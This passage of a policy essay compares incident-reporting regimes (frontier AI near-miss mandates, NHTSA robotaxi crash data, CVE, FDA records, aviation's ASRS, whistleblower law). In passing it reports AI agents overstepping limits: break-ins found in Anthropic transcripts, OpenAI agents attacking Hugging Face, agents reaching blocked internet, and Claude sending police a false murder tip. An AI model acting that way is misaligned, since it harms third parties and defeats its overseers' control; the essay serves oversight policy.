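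The first recommendation is the most controversial. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argued that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses. Its main arguments are that broad definitions would produce so many reports that regulators couldn't find the important ones, and that companies would share less with one another if doing so exposed them to penalties, lawsuits or a duty to report. The Forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would have to comply with any mandate, but the arguments still deserve an answer.

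Whether regulators would receive too many reports to handle depends almost entirely on how the law defines a near miss. Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts flagged 9.2 million of them, but the search found only four serious incidents, so it would make no sense to treat every flag as a near miss. If the industry had ten serious incidents a year, a small office could read all the near-miss reports under either of two ratios that Wei and Heim cite. Their highest estimate, 300 near misses for each serious incident, would produce 3,000 reports a year, or about eight a day. The ratio of harmless to harmful events in a hospital study would produce about 45 a year.

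A bigger danger is that companies would report trivial events to protect themselves. If a report costs $5,000 to prepare and the fine for missing one is $1 million, a company should expect to save money by filing whenever the chance of a fine is above 0.5%. Many of those reports would be worthless. The Forum is right that a mandate needs a precise trigger. The federal definition of a near-miss depends on whether a risk was "reasonably foreseeable", which isn't precise enough to support fines.

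*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a promising alternative. Before deploying a model, developers would have to make a formal case that it is safe for national security. They would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in that case within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a developer that had claimed its agents could not reach the internet would have to report the first agent that did, even if the agent did nothing there. The trigger for reporting would be clearer because the developer would have written it. But developers would have a reason to make fewer and vaguer claims, so a regulator would have to require certain ones.

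The Forum's second argument, about discouraging companies from sharing, is harder to dismiss. Companies already have legal reasons not to write down near misses, and a duty to report them could also discourage companies from looking for them. GovAI accepts part of this argument, which is why it pairs the mandate with safe harbours. A law could also provide that receiving information through a sharing forum doesn't create a duty to report it.

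But the voluntary system has a weak record so far. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including model autonomy. The Forum says this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples. OpenAI had warning signs in May 2026, yet Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public admission in July. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had shared the earlier warnings, which were the kind of near miss the voluntary channel was supposed to carry. Either it hadn't shared them, or they did not prompt the search that found Anthropic's break-ins.

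A mandate might not have worked better, since OpenAI's own leaders had not connected the warnings. But it would at least have required someone to decide whether each warning was reportable and record the decision. Voluntary channels also leave out most researchers. The Forum allows recipients to use shared information for safety research, but so far the recipients are its member companies.

The Forum's objection to tight deadlines is convincing for near misses. A company that has to explain an event within 72 hours may file a confident but wrong account, as Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents shows. Near misses rarely need an emergency response, so rushing the report has little benefit. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and would let companies combine and anonymise them.

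A reasonable compromise would require individual reports only for the most serious near misses, and a quarterly count of the rest by type. This would keep the number of reports manageable and give companies less reason to hide any single event. Companies should also report how many test runs or tasks they monitored, so that careful monitoring doesn't make a company look dangerous.

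## What public incident databases capture

Researchers who can't read the reports that companies send to governments have to work from public databases. Volunteers compile some of these from news coverage. Regulators create others by publishing reports they order companies to file, as NHTSA has done since 2021 for crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems.

### Databases built from the news

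The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors admit an event if somebody alleges that an AI system contributed to harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. They group all the news reports about the event under one incident number. By 2025, the database held more than 1,000 incidents.

Charlie Pownall started a similar volunteer project, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), in 2019. It also has well over 1,000 entries, and it includes controversies as well as harms, such as a public row over a facial recognition system. In 2023, the OECD launched a monitor that uses software to find and classify news articles about AI. It has logged thousands of events, which it separates into incidents, which have led to harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to it.

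These collections are good at showing what kinds of harm occur. Lee, Yang and colleagues analyzed 321 privacy incidents from AIAAIC in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (2024) and identified 12 types of privacy risk that AI creates or makes worse. McGregor notes that The Guardian drew on the AI Incident Database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". No regulator was collecting reports of AI privacy incidents or deepfake fraud in one place.

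Public incident databases don't reliably show how often harm occurs. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The count alone can't show whether AI became more harmful, people used it more, or journalists and editors paid more attention.

A database built from the news also misses anything that journalists don't know about. No such database could have listed the false murder tip that Claude sent to the police until Anthropic disclosed it nearly three months later. Journalists sometimes cover an event without knowing that it involved AI. When a car killed a motorcyclist in Moraine, Ohio, every news outlet called it "a sedan", according to Electrek. A report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA showed that the car was a Model X and that its driver-assistance system had been on.

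### What NHTSA makes companies report

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the vehicle's automated driving or driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The current version took effect in June 2025.

| | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, or a towed vehicle | The same, except for towed vehicles |
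| Report the following month | Lesser crashes with over $1,000 of damage, or any damage if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Nothing |

Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). NHTSA publishes the reports every month. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the regulator estimates that it will receive about 9,100 new crash reports a year, plus updates, and says that reports about driver assistance have informed numerous investigations.

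The deadline starts when a company receives "notice" of a crash, and some companies are slow to find out. Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, not to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies that have the technical ability to detect crashes to be required to do so. NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source, but that doesn't require a company to look for crashes.

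Companies with better data links therefore report more crashes. Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek. Its systems probably drive more miles than any competitor's, and its cars send a lot of data back to the company, so its share of the reports doesn't measure how safe those systems are. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes.

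### Tesla's late reports

Tesla's record shows some of the limits of compulsory reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after finding that many of Tesla's reports described crashes from several months earlier or more. The rules at the time required most of those crashes to be reported within one or five days. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

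In September, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of more than 120 potentially late reports and asked when it first received notice of each crash (NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025)). If Tesla had notice of 120 crashes and reported each one six weeks late, the daily fines would reach the $139 million maximum. But if the fault kept the data from reaching Tesla, the company could argue that the deadlines hadn't started and that it reported on time.

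NHTSA also asked about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla but that might be missing from its filings. These may include some of the worst crashes. Senator Markey's office points out that Tesla's automated system receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Electrek's tracking page, updated in October 2026, still describes Tesla as under investigation over its reporting.

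### What 17 narratives revealed

The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the written narrative. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow, but it withholds any properly claimed information until its chief counsel rules. A company can therefore keep a whole narrative from the public until then by claiming that it is confidential.

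For almost a year, Tesla withheld its narrative of every robotaxi crash, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published detailed accounts of theirs, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Those four companies also withheld some details. Insurance researchers who read the self-driving industry's reports from 2021 to 2024 found some redaction in nearly all the narratives, and a few were entirely blacked out.

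In May 2026, Tesla refiled all 17 of its robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claims. They covered crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. Sorting the narratives by what happened gives this picture:

| What happened, by Tesla's account | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The software drove into a stationary object or vehicle | 5 |
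| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the road, or a tyre punctured | 2 |

Tesla's secrecy had made its crash record look worse than it was. Other people seem to have caused about half of the crashes, including the one that sent someone to hospital, in which an SUV rear-ended a robotaxi moving forward at 2 mph. In the five collisions attributable to the software, the cars were travelling at 1 to 18 mph and hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck, which suggests that the software had trouble with awkward obstacles at close range.

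A careful reader could have guessed some of this from the fields Tesla couldn't redact. In six of the eight crashes caused by other road users, the Tesla's recorded speed was 0 mph. But those fields didn't reveal the remote operators. Tesla had either left the driver type blank or listed the driver as someone inside the car.

Tesla first listed a remote driver in a report about a crash in Houston in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that the operator hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while steering the car out of a dead-end street. It was the third crash under remote control in 22 reports. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over, so three crashes could mean that remote driving is dangerous or that it is routine and nearly always works.

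Readers can also use the narratives to spot repeated failures. In September 2025, a Tesla turned into a car park in Austin and hit a metal chain across the entrance. In May 2026, another did the same in Dallas. In the coded data, both appear only as collisions with fixed objects.

But companies write their own narratives, and NHTSA does not routinely verify them. In a June 2026 report, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but the coded field lists the Tesla as backing up. NHTSA has declined to require independent checks, arguing that they would delay reporting and that it can investigate suspicious reports itself.

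### The driver-assistance reports

Electrek found that Tesla, despite its new openness elsewhere, still blacks out all three fields it is allowed to redact on virtually every report about the driver-assistance systems in its customers' cars, including reports of fatal crashes. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

Electrek has been identifying the fatal crashes by hand. It takes the city, month, time, speed and type of car from a redacted report and looks for a single matching crash in the local news. By mid-October 2026 it had confirmed nine. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on another three.

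In two of the confirmed crashes, first in Florida and then in Arizona, a Tesla was standing still in a live traffic lane when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the driver. Driver assistance had been on in both cars. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla has redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. The software may have stopped them, or the drivers may have fallen ill or braked. Under the 30-second rule, a system can also count as engaged even if the driver switched it off before the impact. NHTSA has the narratives and software versions, which would help researchers choose between these explanations.

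In June, two senators asked NHTSA why it allows these redactions, since it appears to have the power to reject them. NHTSA says federal law forbids it to release information that a company has properly claimed as confidential, but that it will keep reviewing the claims.

### The same crashes over two mileages

Even a complete set of narratives wouldn't show whether Tesla's robotaxis crash unusually often, because companies don't have to tell NHTSA how far their cars drive. Outsiders have estimated the mileage from Tesla's investor updates. Fortune put the fleet at about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November 2025, while Electrek read Tesla's chart as showing about 500,000.

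Two other mileage figures roughly bracket the period of the 17 crashes. Fortune reported an estimate of 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, before the last crash. The Standard later reported Tesla's own total of 2.5 million paid miles, which includes driving after it. The comparison with human drivers also depends on which human crashes are counted. Fortune cites NHTSA's figure of one crash per 500,000 miles and Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles.

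| | 17 crashes in 800,000 miles | 17 crashes in 2.5 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 21.3 | 6.8 |
| Miles per crash | 47,000 | 147,000 |
| Compared with one human crash per 500,000 miles | 10.6 times as many | 3.4 times as many |
| Compared with one human crash per 229,000 miles | 4.9 times as many | 1.6 times as many |

Depending on the mileage estimate, the same 17 crashes can make Tesla's robotaxis look ten times as dangerous as human drivers or only moderately worse. The true paid mileage is somewhere in between, and only Tesla knows it. If the cars also drove a lot without customers, their real crash rates are lower.

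Tesla has chosen methods that favour its driver-assistance software when comparing it with human drivers. According to the Office of Senator Markey, the company compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder crashes. It also counted a crash only if the software had been on within five seconds of it, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window.

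### What the Waymo study found, and what it needed

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage by city, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers.

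The researchers started with 1,692 NHTSA records of self-driving crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, General Motors and Cruise had both reported each Cruise crash. Merging the duplicates left 977 events. The researchers then removed about a quarter of these because a person had been driving, the car wasn't on a public road, or there was no real crash, as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

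Human crash statistics come from police reports, and people don't call the police about every scratch. So the researchers read the 736 remaining narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. Two of the three had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any disagreements. They classed only 22% as definitely or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common.

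The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes for Waymo, so the gap would remain even with a fair amount of misjudgement. The reduction was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, though that result is based on two crashes. The injury figure needs more caution because almost half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average is also a modest standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers.

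Waymo's website breaks its crashes down further and compares them with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. It lists 5 injury crashes involving pedestrians against an expected 66, and 57 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 102. The smaller improvement in front-to-rear crashes is plausible, because even a well-driven car can't do much to avoid being hit from behind. No rule requires Waymo's competitors to publish anything similar.

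The 22% figure also changes the Tesla comparison. If the same share of Tesla's 17 crashes were worth reporting to the police, there would be about four. Four crashes in 800,000 miles is 2.5 times the human rate of one per 500,000 miles, but four in 2.5 million miles is 20% below it. This is only an illustration, because the 22% comes from other companies under an older and broader version of the order. But it shows that nobody outside Tesla can say with confidence whether its robotaxis crash more or less often than people do.

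IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. Reading every narrative won't be feasible as fleets grow. In an April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) had asked for monthly mileage by location, one record per crash, identifiers that stay the same between releases, and a ban on redacting entire narratives.

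NHTSA declined to change the order for now. It said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that collecting mileage would add to the companies' burden. It also rejected compulsory reports of near misses because of the cost. The argument about mileage is weak. NHTSA expects 67 self-driving companies to report crashes, and allows two hours for each report. If a monthly mileage report took just as long, it would add about 1,600 hours a year across all the companies, or 8% more than the order already requires. Self-driving companies surely know how far their cars have driven. NHTSA does plan to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give IIHS and others another chance to ask for changes.

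### One number for each software flaw

Computer security solved the problem of inconsistent identifiers in 1999. Before then, each security tool maker had its own name for the same software flaw, so a customer with two tools couldn't easily tell whether both had found the same one. MITRE, a US nonprofit, started a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw one number. The flaw nicknamed Heartbleed, for example, is CVE-2014-0160. Hundreds of approved organisations, including many software companies, can now assign numbers.

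A CVE entry is a short record that describes a flaw, names the affected products and versions, and links to further information. It works because others can use its number to link related information, such as a patch, a severity score or evidence that criminals are using the flaw. The list's weak point is its reliance on US government money. In April 2025, its funding came within a day of running out before the government extended the contract.

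CVE numbers identify flaws, while the AI databases and NHTSA number events. NHTSA's data therefore doesn't link the two incidents in which Tesla's cars hit metal chains. An AI equivalent of CVE would need to number both flaws and events. Numbering flaws would be harder than for ordinary software, where an engineer can usually point to the faulty code. If two chatbots from different companies both gave dangerous medical advice, an editor would have to decide whether that was one flaw or two. Retraining might also make the dangerous advice less frequent without eliminating it.

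McGregor recommends starting with AI security incidents, because governments already know how to share security data and companies are less afraid of being sued over it. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting. Starting with security makes political sense, but covering only security incidents would leave out most robot accidents and most harm from chatbots.

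### The hidden half of a medical database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a public database, MAUDE, of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Doctors and researchers use it to check whether a device has a history of problems. In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* that the FDA had let some manufacturers send reports to an internal database instead for years. Manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents there since 2016.

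The devices covered included surgical staplers, which surgeons use to close wounds inside the body. For 2016, the public database listed 84 stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the hidden one listed nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen less than 1% of the reported problems.

The exemption was reasonably intended to spare the FDA from processing thousands of near-identical reports about well-known problems, but the FDA could have done that without hiding the totals. It ended the programme in 2019 and released its records of more than 5.7 million incidents since 1999. It later tightened its rules for surgical staplers. Manufacturers can still summarise many malfunctions in one report, but the summaries now go into the public database and state how many events they cover.

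### What an AI database would need

An AI incident database would need compulsory reports from companies, because journalists and volunteers can't supply mileage or software versions. It should still accept outside reports, since companies may not know about or admit to every failure. The road-safety and medical databases suggest five more requirements.

The easiest near misses to collect are events that a company's systems already log. For robotaxis, these include every time a remote operator takes control. For AI agents, they could include every attempt to reach a blocked part of the internet.

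Self-driving companies should report exposure data, meaning miles driven by month, city and whether a person was supervising. For AI agents, the equivalent is the number of monitored tasks of each type. If exact figures would reveal too much about a company's business, it could publish a range. A range of one to two million miles, for example, would determine a fleet's crash rate to within a factor of two, whereas the Tesla estimates differ by a factor of three.

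Each event needs one permanent number, no matter how many companies report it or how often they revise their reports. Known types of failure need their own numbers, as in CVE. The volunteer databases could use the same numbers. A researcher could then match a news story to a company's filing without having to compare timestamps the way Electrek does.

Researchers can't tell whether an update made things better or worse unless they know which version failed. If a company considers a version's name confidential, the regulator can replace it with a code that stays the same across reports. Outsiders could then see, for example, that crashes doubled after a change from version A to version B, without learning anything else about either. A record of an AI agent's failure would also have to list the agent's instructions and tools, because these can change its behaviour as much as a new model does.

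NHTSA's order currently keeps a narrative secret until an official rules against the company's redaction. A better rule would publish it after, say, 30 days unless an official had approved the redaction. Companies would have to mark the specific words they want to withhold, give a reason for each redaction and substitute a general description. They could withhold details of an unpatched security flaw for longer, but only until a set date. If a regulator exempts anyone from filing in public, it should publish the exemption and the number of reports it covers, so that nobody mistakes 84 incidents for the total.

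## Confidential reporting that shields the person or company that reports

In 2023, pilots, air traffic controllers and other US aviation workers voluntarily sent in 106,087 reports of mistakes and hazards, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. People send these reports partly because of reporting immunity, a rule that a report can't be used to punish or sue the person or company that filed it. Wei and Heim note that proposals for AI incident reporting are often modeled on aviation.

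### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying through cloud, 44 miles from Dulles Airport near Washington, when a controller cleared the crew for the approach. The pilots descended to 1,800 feet, below the 3,400-foot minimum their chart gave for that stretch, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that pilots and controllers understood the clearance differently. Pilots expected the controller to mention any altitude limit, while controllers expected pilots to keep themselves clear of the ground.

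Another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier, but missed the mountain and realised after landing what had happened. They told their airline, which had promised not to punish pilots for such reports. The airline then warned its other pilots that "cleared for approach" generally meant they were on their own. NASA's *ASRS* identifies the airline as United and notes that United had no way to share the lesson with other airlines.

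But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, already knew about the confusion. TWA had written to the agency in July 1970, calling the ambiguity potentially disastrous. That December the FAA told controllers to guard against misinterpretation, but the problem persisted, and the NTSB listed the agency's slowness as a contributing factor in the crash. Although a reporting system could have passed United's warning to TWA's pilots, it could not have made the FAA act on a warning it already had.

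### Why pilots did not report to the regulator

Witnesses at the crash hearing testified that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In spring 1975 the FAA responded with the scheme described in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975). If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would discipline nobody for it, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, which asked for a name and signature on the form. People who wanted anonymity had to tick a box, and they got it only as far as the law permitted.

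The scheme received no reports in its first six months, according to Linda Connell, a former director of the system that replaced it, in an interview for *Safety through confidentiality*, by the pilots' association AOPA. Her figure is second-hand, because she joined NASA several years after these events. But Reynard, who directed the same system before Connell, describes aviation workers' misgivings about letting an enforcement agency collect the reports in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*.

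The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the information itself. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does research and has no power over pilots' licences, to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

The FAA had offered a broad waiver of punishment from the start, so a lack of immunity can't explain why pilots stayed away. The main changes were who received the reports and how firmly that organisation promised to keep names confidential.

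### What happens to a report

Anyone can report. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, 53% came from airline and air-taxi pilots. The rest came mainly from private pilots and flight attendants, with smaller numbers from controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. A report then goes through these steps:

1. The reporter fills in a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. To qualify for the waiver of punishment, they must send it within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.
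2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They refer crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the NTSB, with the FAA copied in and the reporter's name attached.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions, but does not check the story with anyone else.
4. NASA removes names and other identifying details. It returns the strip as proof of filing, keeps no copy and destroys the original report. In the public version, an airport may become "ZZZ".
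5. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it. After one alert in 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA can't order anyone to make such a change.
6. Analysts add the most useful reports to a public database. Connell put the share at about 7%.

Reynard distinguishes two parts of the immunity. Use immunity covers the report. The FAA promises not to seek it from NASA or use it, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case. Transactional immunity covers the conduct, so if the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation but won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence.

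FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) limits the second part, the waiver, to inadvertent violations that did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unfit to hold a licence. The FAA must also not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The FAA narrowed the waiver to roughly these terms in 1979, after a dispute over whether reporters needed one at all. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme. He also thought that a reporting system needed use immunity but could manage without transactional immunity.

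### Whether ASRS made flying safer

By its fiftieth anniversary, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA says the reports also contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical moments. In Reynard's day, more than 70% of reports involved human error, and most reporters admitted their own mistakes. Investigators would struggle to get such accounts any other way, especially after a fatal crash.

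NASA says it is impossible to know how many accidents this prevented, and no comparable national air system went without reporting to serve as a control. Flying has become much safer since 1976 for many reasons, including better aircraft, training and air traffic control. After the TWA crash, for instance, the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. FAA's *Boeing 727-231* credits that device and its successor with helping to cut such crashes from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million.

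The alerts are the most direct evidence that reporting has an effect, because someone can check whether anything changed after an alert. In the programme's first quarter, NASA issued 130 alerts, or one for every 11 reports, and received responses to 108 of them. In February 2026, it issued 36, or one for every 246 reports. Alerts may be rarer because the obvious hazards are gone, and many reports now describe the same events. But Connell said in 2018 that the programme's funding had been flat since 1997, so analysts may also be missing hazards.

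The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because, as NASA acknowledges, voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air.

### The close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB then counted how often helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. Michigan Public reports that the airport had 944,179 commercial flights in and out between October 2021 and December 2024, and 15,214 "close-proximity events". In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. That is about 13 events a day, and more than two a month at these shorter distances.

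NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the figures came from a voluntary safety reporting system "that FAA could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. Because the counts are so exact, they presumably come from recorded flight data, which aviation also pools, rather than from pilots' written accounts. In either case, the FAA could have seen the pattern before anyone died.

Gizmodo reports that the FAA reviewed near-collisions case by case, and that the NTSB found no evidence that the FAA had done the annual reviews of helicopter routes it was supposed to do. Near-collisions can look like bad luck when reviewed one at a time, even if thousands on the same route suggest that the route is in the wrong place. The NTSB named the route's position as part of the probable cause. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA failed to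 act on recommendations from local controllers, and that the Army took only a limited part in safety reporting.

The world's best-known reporting culture collected the right data but still failed to prevent the accident. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but nobody responsible for handling incidents connected them.

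### Hospitals and railways

Copies of ASRS have struggled elsewhere, so an honest intermediary is evidently not enough to persuade an industry to take part. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and that some of those later left because they thought it didn't work.

Protection in medicine goes further, covering organisations as well as their staff. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analysis to a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that studies errors from many hospitals and advises them. Courts generally can't order the hospital to hand over material it prepared for this purpose. Patients who sue can still get their medical records.

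In 2019, the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with one of these organisations, and nearly all of those found it valuable. Those figures are much better than the railways', but they measure participation and satisfaction, not injuries. Many of the other hospitals thought joining would duplicate their existing safety work. The government was supposed to combine the organisations' data in a national network of databases, but it published the network's first figures only in 2019, 14 years after the law passed.

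Hospitals can't be sure how far the privilege extends, either. The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep, and Florida's highest court ruled similarly in 2017. These rulings are sensible, since a hospital could otherwise hide a compulsory record by also sending it to a Patient Safety Organization. But they give hospital lawyers a reason to be cautious about what staff write down.

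Legal protection also doesn't help when staff don't recognise a failure. In 2012, the inspector general compared hospital records with staff reports and found that hospitals' own incident systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't thought of the harm as something to report. The Health Care Blog (2009) argues that medicine was wrong to embrace incident reporting so uncritically. It notes that aviation needs no reporting system for crashes because they appear on the news, whereas a hospital can injure a patient without anyone noticing the error. AI is closer to medicine here, because a model's misbehaviour can sit unread in a log for months. Confidential reports can therefore add to automatic monitoring of AI systems but not replace it.

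### What nine industries chose

Wei and Heim compared US incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and found some common patterns in how governments and industries design these systems.

| Design choice | Common pattern |
|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Regulators usually run compulsory systems. Agencies without the power to punish usually run systems meant for learning. |
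| Anonymity | Systems for individuals often protect names. Companies that must report usually have to identify themselves, at least to the agency. |
| Enforcement | Governments generally compel reports of serious harm. Reporting of near misses tends to be voluntary. |
| Follow-up | Regulators can audit or penalise. Other recipients analyse reports and share lessons. |

One reporting system can rarely both enforce rules and gather lessons from failures, because a company that fears a fine will leave out the most useful details. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need several systems. Aviation already has several, and Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes in addition to compulsory accident reports. They also cite a study estimating that US reporting captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, with at least ten other sources adding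 to the main one.

Compulsory reporting can change behaviour as well as provide data. In another study that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Protection from lawsuits probably also matters to voluntary reporters. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports, though they might not do what they said.

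Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their failures affect many industries, whereas aviation failures mostly affect one. AI companies have almost no trade unions, which in aviation helped to design ASRS and persuaded their members to trust it. A regulator that works as closely with companies as the FAA does could also start to put the companies' interests first.

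### Six developers are too few to hide among

Removing names protects a pilot because thousands of others could have written the same report. Only about six companies train the most capable AI models, so a reader can often work out which one had the failure.

Suppose a report contains *d* details, such as the type of test or the tools an agent had, and each would fit any other given company with a probability of one half. If there are *n* possible companies, the chance that the details rule out all but the right one is

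(1 − 1/2^*d*)^(*n* − 1)

If each detail in a report independently fits half of the possible reporters, three details are enough to identify which of six companies reported 51% of the time, and five are enough 85% of the time. If the reporter is one of 50,000 pilots, five details still leave about 1,560 other candidates. The details of a real incident aren't independent, and some are much more distinctive than others. But a useful record of an AI failure would contain at least five: the task, the model version, its instructions, its tools and the date.

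Outsiders can also identify an incident by matching the report with other information. Electrek identified fatal Tesla crashes from little more than a city, a time and a type of car. An AI company's former employees and competitors would know far more. An employee who reports is even easier to trace from inside the company, where perhaps ten people knew about the incident.

A reporting system for AI failures could make reporting companies harder to identify by including robotics groups, smaller developers and companies that build products on other firms' models, and by publishing reports in batches several months late. Both measures would help, but the most important reports would still come from a few companies, and removing enough detail to disguise them would leave researchers with very little to study. AI companies should therefore expect a regulator or a determined reader to identify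 them, so their protection has to come from rules about what others may do with the reports.

### Immunity for staff and immunity for companies

Pilots who report to NASA mostly fear punishment by the regulator, while AI researchers are more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A government can't remove those risks by waiving its own fines, so employees need whistleblower law, which forbids employers from retaliating.

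California's SB 53 protects employees from punishment for reporting, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

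These rules leave out much of what safety researchers need. An engineer on a product team may be the first to notice that an agent has escaped its limits, but might not count as a covered employee. Many near misses fall well short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Other California law protects employees more broadly when they report a suspected legal violation to the government, but an alarming test result may not violate any law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to outside researchers, so it would be unlikely to help someone like the three OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs after allegedly passing material to a safety organisation.

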